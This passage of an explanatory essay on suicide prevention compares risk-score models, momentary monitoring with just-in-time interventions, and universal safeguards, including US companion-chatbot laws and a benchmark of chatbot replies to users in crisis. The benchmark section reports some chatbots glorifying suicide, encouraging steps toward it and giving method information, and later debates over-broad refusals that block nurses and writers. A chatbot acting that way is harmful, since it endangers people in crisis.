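The formula doesn't determine where p comes from, but health economics provides one source. *Accuracy Requirements for Cost-effective Suicide Risk Prediction Among Primary Care Patients* (2021), by Ross, Zuromski, Kessler and colleagues, reports the simulation that Spittal and colleagues criticised. Ross and colleagues counted a programme as cost-effective if it gained a year of life in full health for at most $150,000.

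They compared two kinds of help. Safety planning with follow-up calls costs about $96 per patient and, in pooled trials, reduced suicide attempts by 17%. Cognitive behavioural therapy costs $1,088 and reduced them by 53%. The calls were worth paying for if at least 0.8% of flagged patients would otherwise attempt suicide within a year, and the therapy if at least 1.7% would. These percentages work much like p. The Coley model's flags are right about 4% of the time over only 90 days, so they exceed both thresholds.

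Ross and colleagues note that doctors accept similar odds in other areas of medicine. US guidelines recommend anticoagulants for people with an irregular heartbeat once their yearly risk of stroke exceeds 0.6% to 2%. This comparison is a good answer to anyone who thinks a predictive value of 2% is absurd. It is a weaker argument for using the scores now, because the trials behind the simulation mostly enrolled people who had come to an emergency department, often after an attempt. In 2021 there was no evidence on whether the same help works for outpatients identified by a model.

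The result depends heavily on that gap. At 95% specificity, the calls need a sensitivity of 17%. That rises to 34% if the calls work half as well as assumed, and to 57% if the health system will pay only $50,000 for a healthy year. The expected gain is also modest. With a sensitivity of 25%, the calls would lower the yearly suicide rate from 15.3 to 14.8 per 100,000, and therapy would lower it to 13.8. Ross and colleagues conclude that the models deserve pilot projects, but that it would be premature to use their results to guide a large-scale launch.

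The simulation may also leave out some benefits. *Using Administrative Data to Predict Suicide After Psychiatric Hospitalization* (Kessler, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) points out that patients at high risk of suicide are also more likely to suffer disabling injuries, die violently in other ways and be readmitted. Intensive help might reduce those risks too. Someone who would never have attempted suicide counts as a false alarm in the formula but may still benefit from the call.

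The least burdensome response to a high risk score is to ask the patient about suicide. VUMC News' *AI tested for alerting clinicians of suicide risk at three VUMC clinics* (2025) describes a trial in neurology clinics at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, where a flag from Walsh's model only prompted the doctor to assess suicide risk. A false alarm there takes a few minutes of conversation. Doctors assessed the patient after 42% of pop-up alerts, but after only 4% when the system just displayed the risk in the patient's chart. Even a well-chosen threshold does little good if staff do not notice the flag. The US veterans' health service goes further by having clinicians contact the patients with the highest scores, through its REACH VET programme.

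### Accuracy across racial and ethnic groups

A score that beats chance overall may not do so for particular groups. In a separate study from 2021, Coley's team tested two models that predict suicide death after outpatient mental health visits. According to MDedge, a medical news site, one model identified nearly half of the visits followed by a suicide among White patients, but only 7% among patients of colour. The other identified 41% of these visits for White patients, 3% for Black patients and 7% for American Indian and Alaskan Native patients.

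If the cut-off was the top 5% of scores, which is common in this field, a lottery for the same number of places would have reached about 5% of the cases in every group. That is more than the 3% the model reached among Black patients.

The team's explanation, reported in Psychiatric News (2021), is that the models rely on health records and may therefore be less accurate for people with poorer access to care. Someone with undiagnosed depression gets the same score as someone who has never been depressed. A service that rationed help by such a score would give the least help to patients the health system had already served badly.

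Haroz, Rebman and colleagues (2024), in *Performance of Machine Learning Suicide Risk Models in an American Indian Population*, tested existing models on 16,835 patients, 85% of them American Indian. Earlier tests included few American Indian patients. The Vanderbilt validation study reported none in its sample, and they made only 1.1% of the visits in the primary care sample that Simon's team used. Spittal and colleagues took from the 2024 study a result with a positive likelihood ratio of 1.3, which means a flag gave clinicians almost no information.

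Differences in accuracy do not always favor the same group. In *Prospective validation of an electronic health record-based, real-time suicide risk model*, Walsh and colleagues (2021) calculated that clinicians would have to screen 176 Black patients, or 373 White patients, to find one who went on to attempt suicide. The model's flags were therefore right more often for Black patients. It could still have missed a larger share of the Black patients who attempted suicide, because a model that flags only the most obvious cases in a group will be right about many of the people it flags.

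Small numbers make this hard to measure. In one comparison in *Evaluating model generalizability for suicide attempt risk prediction*, sensitivity for Black patients could only have been 0% or 100%, because just one had attempted suicide. Supporters of scores should still want these checks before a hospital uses a model. Coley told MDedge, "You have to look." If a model misses at-risk patients in a group, the hospital could lower the threshold for that group, which would cause more false alarms, or select people for help in some other way.

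### Ninety days and tonight

Simon and colleagues chose a 90-day period because clinics usually take weeks or months to deliver help. Their 30-day forecasts were about as accurate. They agree that risk varies between visits and that records leave out job loss, bereavement and relationship breakdown, which may well explain why someone is in danger in a particular week.

Such a model would count Ana's attempt three years ago as one within five years but not within one year. Her two nights without sleep and the quarrel with her sister would enter the record only if she told a clinician, and even then the model has no item for the quarrel. If she had no appointment that week, the model would not produce a new score. Between a third and a half of people who attempt or die by suicide have had no recent mental health treatment or diagnosis, so this model would never have scored them.

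Forecasts over shorter periods are also harder to act on, because the harm is rarer and a larger share of flags are false alarms. Spittal and colleagues observe that for people who have just left psychiatric hospital, the most useful forecasts cover periods from the next day or two to the next month. About 6.5% of these people harm themselves within a year, but only 2.1% do so in the first four weeks. A flag that multiplied the odds by 20, about twice what current models achieve, would be right 58% of the time over the year and 30% over the four weeks.

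A patient in the top 5% of scores has a 5.4% chance of an attempt in 90 days, which averages about 1 in 1,700 per night. In the top 0.5%, the average is about 1 in 700. The real risk must be far higher on some nights than on others, but the score is the same on all of them. A clinic can use it to decide to phone Ana this month and help her write a safety plan, but not to decide whether she needs a call on Wednesday in particular.

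## The case for following risk as it changes

A risk score that stays the same all week cannot show which day is most dangerous. Matthew Nock, Evan Kleiman, David Rudd, Craig Bryan and other US psychologists think this is a large part of why suicide prediction has done so poorly. They argue that researchers have relied on facts that change slowly, such as diagnoses and past attempts, to forecast a risk that changes quickly. They propose measuring each person repeatedly and offering help when that person's state changes. Not all of them oppose risk scores. Nock and Kate Bentley have worked on both approaches, and a clinic could use a score to decide whom to follow closely.

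### Why Monday?

Bryan and Rudd (2016), in *The Importance of Temporal Dynamics in the Transition From Suicidal Thought*, illustrate the problem with Jim, an invented man who dies by suicide on a Monday. Anyone investigating his death would probably find depression, hopelessness or a history of abuse. But most of these were also present on Sunday, and perhaps a month earlier, so they don't explain why he died that Monday.

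Bryan and Rudd draw two paths that Jim's risk might have taken over his last 39 weeks. On the first, his risk is often high, swings widely, and is mostly falling shortly before he dies. On the second, it is low and fairly steady until it rises sharply in the final two weeks. A clinician who measured Jim's risk once, in week 1, would have had reasonable warning on the first path but not on the second. A single measurement in week 17 might have been no use on either. A single measurement would have given good warning on both paths only in the last two weeks.

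A University of Pennsylvania study found something similar in real patients. According to PhillyVoice's *Mental health check-ins to smartphones may monitor suicide risk better* (2026), 62 veterans and serving military personnel in regular therapy received four short surveys every other day for about a month. Their peak suicidal urges between sessions predicted later suicidal thoughts better than their average urges did. The researchers point out that a patient with moderate thoughts all week and one with a single intense spike may give similar ratings in the therapist's office. This is a good reason to ask patients about suicidal urges between appointments, although the study predicted thoughts rather than attempts.

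It is less clear how far rapid changes in risk explain the poor record of prediction. *The Brief Suicide Cognitions Scale*, which also favours the theory described next, presents such changes as only one possible reason.

### Fluid vulnerability theory

Rudd proposed fluid vulnerability theory in 2006 to explain why some people stay at risk for years while their crises come and go. In this theory, everyone has a baseline risk that depends on things that change slowly or not at all, such as genes and past trauma. An event can set off a "suicidal mode", a temporary state in which thoughts, feelings, bodily arousal and behaviour reinforce one another. *Web-Based Eye Movement Desensitization and Reprocessing for Adults With Suicidal Ideation* notes that the trigger can be internal or external, so it might be a memory or a quarrel. When the episode ends, the person returns to their own baseline,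 which may still be high.

Some invented arithmetic shows why the baseline matters so much. Suppose an episode begins when baseline and stress add up to 10, and ends when they fall below 10. Someone with a baseline of 8 needs only 2 points of stress to start an episode, while someone with a baseline of 3 needs 7. Now give both people a shock of 8 points that fades by one point a day. The first person's episode lasts six days and the second person's lasts one. (The real theory is less tidy, because the factors also affect each other.)

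Ana's earlier attempt suggests a raised baseline. Her sister had the same quarrel on Wednesday and may have been over it by bedtime.

One episode may also make later ones easier to start. *First- and Second-Generation Psychological Theories of Suicidal Behaviour* explains that each activation of a mode lowers the threshold for the next. In the arithmetic above, the threshold would drop from 10 to 9.

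Bryan and Rudd (2018), in *Nonlinear Change Processes During Psychotherapy*, studied 76 US soldiers receiving brief cognitive behavioural therapy for acute suicide risk. Among soldiers with several past attempts, suicidal thinking tended to settle at either a low or a high level, and was unstable in between. Soldiers with one attempt or none had only the low stable level. This fits the idea that repeated episodes make people more vulnerable, but it also fits the idea that people whose suicidal thinking already moved between two levels were more likely to make repeated attempts.

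*Patterns of change in suicide ideation signal the recurrence of suicide attempts* reports that, among outpatients who had made a first attempt, the severity of suicidal thoughts was not associated with another attempt during follow-up. However, the patients who made another attempt had suicidal thoughts that varied more over the course of treatment. This matters for anyone who relies on a single severity rating. But measuring variability takes many ratings, so it may be more useful for identifying who is at risk than for predicting when they are at risk.

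Neither study directly tests whether a smaller event is enough to start an episode in someone with a high baseline. *Use of the Brief Suicide Cognitions Scale as a screening tool* found signs of raised vulnerability among gambling clinic patients who were not in crisis, which fits the theory, but the study has no data on what happened to them later.

### The cusp model

Bryan and Rudd's two stable levels also appear in the cusp model, a mathematical model that researchers have borrowed from the study of ecosystems and other complex systems. *A network perspective on suicidal behavior* (de Beurs, Bockting and colleagues, 2021) explains how it might apply to suicide, starting from a feedback loop in which feeling defeated makes a person feel trapped, feeling trapped leads to suicidal thoughts, and those thoughts deepen the sense of defeat. Risk rises and falls smoothly with stress when the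 loop is weak, but can jump when it is very strong.

In the standard form of the model, a person's state x changes at this rate:

rate of change of x = a + bx − x³

Here a is stress and b is the strength of the feedback. Both a and x are measured from a midpoint, so negative values mean stress or risk below the midpoint. The person settles where the rate is zero. When b is zero or negative, each level of stress has only one such state, so risk does not jump.

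With b = 3, a person in the low-risk state at a = −2 has x = −2. As stress rises from −2 to 2, x rises only to −1. At that point the low-risk state disappears, and even a slight further increase in stress makes x jump to about 2. The person then stays in the high-risk state until stress falls back to −2. Between those limits both states are possible, and the person's current state depends on which one they were in before. This dependence on the past is called hysteresis.

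If the model is right, something as small as a quarrel can set off a sudden crisis, so a clinician who looks for a major event may not find one. A service may also end support too early if it does so once stress returns to its earlier level. On this view, ChatGPT's safety summaries are a sensible precaution, though they expire whether or not the person has recovered.

Under the model, slower recovery from small setbacks should also be a sign that someone is near a tipping point. A person who usually gets over a hopeless evening by morning might need three days. In repeated surveys, each answer would look more like the one before, and the answers would swing more widely over time.

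This is promising, but a clinic could not yet use it to trigger alerts. In 2021, de Beurs and colleagues knew of only one study that had applied these ideas to suicidal behaviour, the one with the 76 soldiers. The model predicts the two stable levels, but they don't show that a small stress caused the jump or that stress had to fall further before recovery. There is also no settled way to analyse the data. De Beurs and colleagues describe an exercise in which 12 research teams received the same patient's survey data, chose different methods and got different results.

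### Just-in-time adaptive interventions

A just-in-time adaptive intervention adjusts the type and timing of a person's support as their state and surroundings change. In *Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions for Suicide Prevention*, Coppersmith, Dempsey and colleagues (2022) argue that weekly therapy is badly matched to suicide risk because the last steps from suicidal thoughts to an attempt typically take days or hours. They also note that apps users must open themselves rely on people in crisis knowing they need help and having the energy to look for it.

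Such an intervention has four parts. Decision points are the times when it could act. Tailoring variables are the information that triggers it. Intervention options are the kinds of support on offer, including none. A decision rule uses the tailoring variables to select an option at each decision point.

In *A methodological proof-of-concept of a data-driven, personalized, blended digital health intervention*, Kuehn, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) tested PRECISE, a treatment with some of these features. Five people aged 19 to 22 with recent suicidal thoughts were to answer five surveys a day for six weeks and meet a coach once a week. The table compares the study's safety alert with the rule Coppersmith and colleagues had proposed.

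| Part | Alert used by Kuehn and colleagues | Rule proposed by Coppersmith and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Decision points | Five surveys a day, plus any the person starts | After each of six surveys a day |
| Tailoring variable | Intent to die, rated 1 to 5, or a reported attempt | Suicidal thoughts, rated 0 to 10 |
| Support | Staff contact the person to assess risk, and may call an emergency contact | Nothing, a list of crisis services, an automated message encouraging the person to seek help, or a clinician's call |
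| Rule | Act on a rating above 4 or any attempt | 0: nothing; 1–3: list; 4–9: automated message; 10: call |

The coaching in PRECISE followed a second, slower rule. Software estimated which emotions went with suicidal thoughts in each person's data, and the coach checked that estimate with the person before choosing what to teach. If one emotion stood out, such as fear, the coach taught skills for handling it. If several did, the coach taught ways to get through a crisis without acting on it.

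Three of the five people completed the treatment, and the other two left in the second week. On average, participants answered 86% of the scheduled surveys. Suicidal thoughts and behaviours were less severe after treatment and six weeks later, with large effect sizes of 1.33 to 2.00. But the study had no control group, and people who join a study because of recent suicidal thoughts often improve anyway.

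The alert was barely tested. Only one rating of intent to die reached 4, and the published rule required a rating above 4. PRECISE is therefore useful evidence that a clinic can run this kind of system, but not that the system catches crises. It is also only partly "just in time", since someone who needed a new skill between sessions might have had to wait until the next one.

The rule proposed by Coppersmith and colleagues acts faster, but nobody knew whether it matched the right support to each level, such as an automated message for a person who answered 9. The team suggested testing this with a micro-randomised trial, in which software picks one of the suitable options at random at each decision point. Researchers can then compare many moments in the same person's life. Tundra Space's *Micro-randomized Trial to Assess Brief, Just-in-time Interventions* describes such a trial, which began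 in November 2024, planned to enrol 185 adults and is due to finish in December 2026.

### Personal and common thresholds

PRECISE used personal data to choose what to teach, but its alert had a common threshold, so a rating of 5 triggered the same response for everyone. An earlier pilot, listed on the trial-records website Syfrah, also used common thresholds, including 8 or more out of 10 for suicidal urges. A personal threshold instead depends on how far someone has moved from their usual level. Tundra Space's *BRITE 2.0* describes a safety-planning app for adolescents that comes closer to this by sending material when a user's emotional distress increases.

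The two kinds of threshold can give completely different results. Suppose Ana and two other patients rate their suicidal thoughts from 0 to 10. The common alert goes off when anyone's rating reaches 7. The personal alert goes off when a rating is more than two standard deviations (a measure of how much the ratings usually vary) above that person's average.

| Person | Average | Standard deviation | Personal alert above | Tonight | Which alert goes off |
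|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | Personal |
| Ben | 7 | 0.5 | 8 | 7 | Common |
| Carla | 4 | 2.5 | 9 | 8 | Common |

The common threshold misses Ana, even though a 5 is very unusual for her. It flags Ben on most nights, so staff may soon stop paying attention to his alerts. The personal threshold does not flag Ben, although he may need a lot of help every day.

Carla's case is a bigger problem for tracking change. Her ratings swing widely, which raises her personal threshold, but wide swings also distinguished the outpatients described above who later made an attempt. This kind of threshold is therefore least sensitive for some of the people who are most vulnerable according to the theory.

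Personal thresholds also take time to set, because they depend on data about what is usual for each person. Kuehn and colleagues gave everyone the same first two coaching sessions while the data built up. If someone gets worse slowly over several months, their running average will rise too, and the alert may never go off. It makes more sense to use both a personal threshold to catch unusual changes and a common one that triggers a response for anybody.

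### Burden, silence and candour

The most obvious objection to repeated measurement is that it is tiring. In *A Social Support Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention for Individuals With Depressive Symptoms* (Elmer, Wolf and colleagues, 2025), 25 people waiting for psychotherapy each completed about six surveys a day over 18 days and received less than one prompt a day to seek support, so most of their effort went into answering surveys.

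Supporters reply that people tolerate frequent surveys well. In *Development, feasibility, and acceptability of a smartphone-based ecological momentary assessment*, 50 young people answered about 80% of the surveys they received three times a day for four weeks, and found them minimally burdensome. That is reassuring for a month of surveys, but a vulnerable person may need support for years. Payment may also encourage people to respond. Kuehn and colleagues paid 50 cents a survey and a $25 bonus for completing more than 80%, which few health services would do.

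More seriously, people may stop answering when they are in most danger. Coppersmith and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to become less receptive to help as their suicidal thoughts grow more severe. In *Quality of engagement with in-the-moment digital CBT during periods of distress*, Ball, Flics and colleagues (2026) likewise start from the premise that therapy skills are hard to practise when distress is high. One response is to offer some of the support earlier, while the person is still willing to use it, but this gives up part of the precision that made the approach attractive.

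Another option is to collect data that don't depend on people answering questions. In *Position paper on symbiotic intelligence in healthcare*, Krumsvik, Høydal and Høydal (2026) propose using wearable sensors to track sleep, heart rate and activity alongside brief daily questions, with human carers still in charge. But Coppersmith and colleagues say it is unknown whether wearables can identify suicidal thoughts. More revealing data are also more intrusive. For *Passive vs Active Nighttime Smartphone Use as Markers of Next-Day Suicide Risk*, researchers took a screenshot every five seconds while participants used their phones.

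Constant monitoring may also change what people disclose. Someone who knows that a rating of 10 brings a phone call, and perhaps a call to a relative, has a reason to answer 9. Coppersmith and colleagues list fear of losing autonomy as a cause of under-reporting. The usual defense of monitoring is that asking about suicide does not make people more suicidal, and Coppersmith and colleagues cite two meta-analyses in support, but this does not address under-reporting.

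Past monitoring studies may overstate how candid people are when their answers have consequences. Coppersmith and colleagues describe a review of 59 such studies, of which only 58% reported checking answers and intervening during the study. In the others, an honest answer may have had no immediate consequence. A service that monitors people in order to help them has to act on their answers, so it should at least tell them beforehand which answers lead to which response.

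Somebody also has to be available when the alert arrives. Lily Brown, who led the Pennsylvania study, told her university that clinicians worry about liability if they assess risk between sessions and then can't respond to an emergency. Her team sent its surveys between 8 a.m. and 9 p.m., so Ana might have answered Wednesday's last survey before the worst of the night began. PRECISE let people start a survey themselves at any hour, but only one of the five participants did.

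## The case for safeguards that apply to every user

Some public health researchers argue that protection shouldn't depend on identifying who is in danger. They would make everyone's surroundings safer, so that a safeguard is already in place during a crisis, whether or not anyone saw it coming. US state legislators have written parts of this view into laws on companion chatbots. Supporters accept that most people under a universal safeguard were never going to harm themselves, and think this is fine as long as the safeguard is only a small burden on each person.

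### Rose's population strategy

*Sick individuals and sick populations* (Rose, 1985) contrasts two ways of preventing disease. A high-risk strategy finds and protects the people most likely to fall ill, while a population strategy tries to lower everyone's risk. The argument for the population strategy is that many people at small risk can produce more cases than a few at high risk. For example, mothers under 30 each had a very low chance of having a baby with Down's syndrome, but there were so many of them that they had half of all affected babies, while mothers aged 40 or over had 13%.

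Similarly, 57% of suicide attempts in the health records that Simon's team studied came after visits outside the top 5% of risk scores. Rose also warned that screening has to be repeated when what it measures is unstable. He gave the example of cholesterol, which changes far more slowly than suicidal intent.

*A Markov chain model for studying suicide dynamics* (Yip, So and colleagues, 2014) applies the argument to Hong Kong. Each year, people in the model can become mentally ill, recover, or die by suicide or another cause. Newborns replace the dead, which keeps the population at 7 million. The yearly suicide rate is 250 per 100,000 among the mentally ill and about 8 per 100,000 among healthy people. Once the model reaches a steady state, lowering the rate by 1 per 100,000 prevents 67 deaths a year among healthy people, compared with about two among the mentally ill.

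This difference arises mostly because the healthy group is 28 times as large. A reduction of 1 per 100,000 is also 12% of a healthy person's risk but only 0.4% of a mentally ill person's. If a programme cut both groups' risk by a tenth, it would prevent about 56 deaths among the healthy and 59 among the mentally ill. Yip and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusion holds only if lowering risk is at least as practicable among healthy people, and they left costs out. Their model does not show that universal measures are better in general, but it is a good reason not to rely on psychiatric care alone, since about half of the suicides in it happen among people who are not mentally ill.

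### Limiting access to lethal means

A government can restrict access to the means of suicide without having to identify who is suicidal. It can change a dangerous product, limit its sale or make a particular place safer. Yip and colleagues list such restrictions among the universal programmes that have reduced suicides at modest cost, citing a 2012 review in *The Lancet* that Yip led.

The measure suits people whose state changes quickly. If Ana's intention lasts a few hours and the measure keeps a lethal means out of her reach until morning, she may be out of danger by then, as long as she doesn't find another that is just as lethal.

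The closest a chatbot company can come to restricting physical access is to withhold information about methods. Evidence about physical access supports such refusals only by analogy, because a refusal removes nothing from anyone's home and a determined user can look elsewhere. The analogy still has some force, because a refusal at least adds delay, and a chatbot can do what a web page cannot, which is fit its instructions to one person's circumstances and answer follow-up questions.

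Supporters of universal safeguards would add several other rules, though most still require the company to recognise something.

| Rule | What the company has to recognise |
|---|---|
| Refuse information about methods | The request |
| Let no character encourage self-harm | The chatbot's own reply |
| Limit companion features for minors | The user's age |
| Prompt breaks in long sessions | The time elapsed |
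| Keep a route to crisis help on screen | Nothing |

If the chatbot offers crisis resources only after a suicidal message, it must first detect that message. Refusals can also miss risky questions. If Ana's question on Wednesday would look ordinary coming from anyone else, the company can block it only by refusing that question to everybody.

### What chatbots did in MIRROR-Eval

Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, tested how publicly available chatbots respond to people in crisis. Most of the team work for Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency. Their benchmark, MIRROR-Eval, has six invented users, from a 13-year-old girl to a 68-year-old widow. Each comes in two versions, one with suicidal thoughts but no plan and one with an explicit plan.

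A language model played each of these users in ten 20-turn conversations with each of eight chatbot configurations, for a total of 960 conversations. Another model, GPT-5.4, then labelled every chatbot reply for nine harmful behaviours, such as glorifying suicide or describing methods, and seven protective ones, such as referring the user to help.

| Configuration | Harmful behaviours per conversation | Conversations with five or more |
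|---|---|---|
| Character.AI, "Bully Cheerleader" | 17.4 | 87% |
| Character.AI, "Best Friend" | 15.9 | 85% |
| Character.AI, "Therapist" | 15.0 | 93% |
| Replika | 12.0 | 77% |
| Grok 4.3 | 12.0 | 83% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.6 | 36% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.1 | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.4 | 10% |

The four companion configurations averaged 15.1 harmful behaviours per conversation, compared with 5.0 for the four general models. One reply can show several behaviours. Without Grok, the general models averaged about 2.7. A product's label as a companion or a general assistant is therefore only a rough guide to how safely it responds.

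Rules that apply to every user would have covered many of these replies. The companion apps almost never gave information about suicide methods to users without a suicide plan, but did so about 0.9 times per conversation with users who had one. GPT-5.5 never gave it to either group. In 71% of conversations with users who had a plan, the companion apps glorified suicide, encouraged steps toward it or gave method information. They referred these users to crisis help in 18% of conversations, compared with 97% for the general models. In one case, a Character.AI filter interrupted after 18 turns about an explicit plan, and the conversation then resumed.

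Chatbots that recognised danger did not reliably reply safely. Grok recognised the risk in 85% of conversations and showed five or more harmful behaviours in about as many. This is the benchmark's best evidence for universal rules, because better detection would have done little to improve the replies of a chatbot that already recognised the danger and still replied badly.

### What simulated users and a model judge cannot show

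MIRROR-Eval uses simulated conversations, so it measures what chatbots write, not how those replies affect people. It also cannot show how often real conversations follow the same course, since a real person might leave after two bad replies or talk to the same companion chatbot every night for a year. The simulated users' language and family circumstances reflect life in Singapore, and chatbots may reply differently to users elsewhere.

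Another weakness of the labels is that the six experts who reviewed the definitions of the behaviours did not check whether GPT-5.4 had applied them correctly to the transcripts. Two of the six disagreed with the definition of "substituting professional care", which was the companion apps' most common harmful behaviour with users who had a plan. Liao and colleagues revised the rubric in response to the experts' comments. Excluding that behaviour would lower the averages to about 11 for companion apps and 4 for general models, so the gap would remain.

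Liao and colleagues also acknowledge that a single judge may favour some companies' models, and OpenAI made both GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. The judge may flag more replies when a user's plan is explicit, which would exaggerate the difference between the two versions of each user. The large gaps between products are more reliable than the exact counts.

### Which legal duties depend on detection

*What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the US states that have passed laws on companion chatbots. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are in force in December 2026, and the other nine take effect in 2027. All twelve require companies to detect expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer the user to help, so no state relies on universal safeguards alone.

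New York's law took effect on 5 November 2025, according to Mitrani, in *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*. California's, known as SB 243, followed on 1 January 2026. These are their main duties:

| Duty | New York | California | Depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell users that the chatbot is an AI | Every user | Every user who could reasonably be misled | Neither age nor risk |
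| Have a protocol to prevent suicide and self-harm content | No | Every user | The chatbot's reply |
| Refer users to crisis services | Users who express suicidal thoughts or self-harm | Users who express suicidal thoughts or self-harm | Detection |
| Remind users to take a break every three hours | No | Known minors | Age |
| Take reasonable measures against sexually explicit content | No | Known minors | Age |

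The New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) calls for companies to make "reasonable efforts" to detect and address suicidal expressions. A New Yorker who is in danger but writes nothing explicit may therefore get only the notice that the companion is an AI. The Rockland County Business Journal reports that this notice must appear at the start of each session and every three hours.

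*Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) describes a second, more demanding California statute, signed in September 2026, that requires companies either to determine every user's age or to give everyone the protections meant for children. From July 2027, the default settings for children will limit use to one hour per session and two hours a day, and will turn off notifications and memory of earlier conversations. Only a parent will be able to change these settings.

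Part of Adam's Law still depends on a forecast. If a company determines that there is a "credible and imminent threat" of suicide or self-harm, it must alert a linked parent or give the child a direct route to a crisis line. The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), also appears to leave a gap, because it deletes SB 243's duties toward known minors, including the break reminder, from 1 January 2027, six months before most of the replacements begin.

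New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) bans twelve "unsafe" chatbot features from 1 January 2027 unless the company has established that the user is an adult. These features include flattery, claims to have human emotions, encouragement of secrecy, and replies that promote or facilitate suicide or self-harm. The law covers both general and companion chatbots.

One of the twelve bans could make it harder to track risk as it changes. It bars a chatbot from using information about a minor's health or personal life that is from an earlier session or more than twelve hours old. Read literally, this would stop ChatGPT from using a safety note about a teenager's crisis two days earlier. California avoids the problem by exempting information needed for the child's safety.

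Another ban covers unprompted questions about a user's emotions that go beyond a direct response. A cautious company might then hesitate to let its chatbot ask a withdrawn teenager about suicide. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a US nonprofit, said more broadly in ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) that it was unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends and prohibited behaviour begins. New York's attorney general can and should issue rules to clarify this.

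### The FDA committee's advice

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software intended to treat illness. In November 2025 its Digital Health Advisory Committee considered a hypothetical prescription chatbot that would provide therapy to adults with major depression. General-purpose chatbots were outside the meeting's scope, so the committee's advice applies to them only by extension.

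According to the FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025), the committee discussed a one-tap button that would connect a patient to further help. It also discussed limits on screen time, reminders of what the device is for, and labels with crisis information and warnings about overuse. These measures would work even if the software didn't detect a crisis, although someone in a crisis would have to press the button.

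In addition to these measures, the committee wanted a clinician to examine each patient before prescribing the device, and the patient to have a plan in case symptoms got worse. FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) adds that members wanted trials to report how often a device missed a safety event. They saw much greater risk in a version sold without a prescription, and wanted stronger evidence and continuous clinician oversight for children and adolescents.

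Diana Zuckerman, president of the National Center for Health Research, criticised the FDA's distinction between wellness apps and medical devices, telling the meeting that vulnerable users may move quickly from mild problems to a crisis. Her point also supports putting basic crisis protections in an app meant only for everyday stress, because some users will get worse after they download it.

### What universal rules cost everyone else

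A refusal that applies to everyone also blocks a nurse checking a dangerous dose and a novelist writing about a death. It can also hurt the people it is meant to protect, if the chatbot shuts down the conversation when someone discloses suicidal thoughts. MIRROR-Eval cannot measure these harms because it has no label for refusing a harmless request and all its simulated users were suicidal.

The best reply is to keep the rule narrow. A chatbot can withhold details of methods and still talk about suicide, grief or a character in a novel. When the simulated 13-year-old wrote that everyone would be better off without her, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 both asked her directly about harming herself and kept talking. The chatbot will still refuse some legitimate requests, and nurses will have to use a professional reference instead.

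Time limits are harder to justify for adults. Rose recognised that when a measure burdens everyone about equally, it is more worthwhile for people at high risk because they benefit most. Only a tiny share of users show signs of danger in a given week, so a universal rule must place almost no burden on everyone else, like the leaflet in the net benefit example. Withholding method details probably meets that standard, but a two-hour daily limit on every adult would not.

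If the stricter rules apply only to minors, adults avoid the limits but still face age checks. Eichen and Leong report that California's proposed standard, which would apply when a device's own age signal is not enough, allows face scans, government identification and cryptographic proofs, but not a user's own statement of age. New York's new law requires companies to offer at least one method that either avoids government identification or keeps the user anonymous, and generally to delete the data after the check. These requirements are sensible and reduce the loss of privacy, but they do not eliminate it.

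Age is also a poor guide to where chatbots behave worst. When users had a plan, the companion apps in MIRROR-Eval averaged 29 harmful behaviours per conversation with the 68-year-old widow, 25 with a 19-year-old man, 18 with a 17-year-old boy and 16 with the 13-year-old girl. Six invented people are too few to show how age affects replies in general, but rules that covered only minors would not have protected the two users who fared worst, and they wouldn't protect Ana, who is 24. So the rule against encouraging self-harm should cover adults as well.

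### Lonely users

For some people, a chatbot is the easiest source of support to reach, and limits on companion features may take away something they value. The FDA committee thought therapy devices could help people in rural areas and young people who cannot see a therapist because of stigma or their parents' resistance. Nicholas Jacobson of Dartmouth College told the meeting that his team's chatbot, Therabot, had improved symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders in a randomised trial. But experts wrote its training material and staff reviewed every message during the trial, so the result provides little evidence about ordinary companion apps.

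MIRROR-Eval gives some reason to think that safer chatbots need not be colder. With users who had suicidal thoughts but no plan, the general models showed nonjudgmental listening 11.3 times per conversation and encouraged contact with other people 3.6 times, compared with 6.8 and 0.7 times for the companion apps. Anthony Becker, a military psychiatrist, told the FDA committee that some patients had formed attachments to AI tools that undermined their plans to see more people. This is clinical experience rather than a study, but it is a reason not to assume that all time spent with an AI companion is supportive.

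These replies are not conclusive. A 20-turn test cannot measure what a teenager loses when a companion they have used for months no longer remembers them. A session limit may also end a conversation during a crisis. The one-hour default in Adam's Law has no stated exception for a child in crisis, although the company must separately provide crisis referrals. Companies could reduce this risk by letting users reach human help after the session ends.

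### Too weak for the few in danger

Critics can fairly say that a measure mild enough for everyone will do little for someone who intends to die tonight. A harmful 20-turn conversation will usually end long before the user sees a reminder to take a break after three hours. Brooke Trainum, a speaker at the FDA meeting, said that people often ignore frequent alerts. Whether a crisis-line message changes what people do is a separate question.

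Some universal rules are stronger than others. Committee member Tom Maddox argued that reminders alone cannot overcome people's tendency to trust automated systems, and that regulators may need to limit what these systems can do. A firm ban on providing method information or encouragement applies to everyone but matters most when the person asking is in danger. Other users lose little because they rarely want either.

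Supporters of universal prevention generally want to keep individual care as well. Rose thought the population and high-risk strategies were not usually in competition. *Beyond Risk Prediction* proposes offering preventive support to everyone and more intensive treatment to people in imminent danger. It concedes that providers still need to identify risk wherever they must decide who needs services most.

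The same division of labour makes sense for chatbots. On Wednesday night, universal rules can keep a chatbot from giving Ana instructions or encouraging her, and can make it show her a button for a crisis line. If she doesn't press it, nobody will contact her unless the company or someone who knows her notices that she is in danger.

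## How quickly suicidal thoughts change, and whether models can follow them

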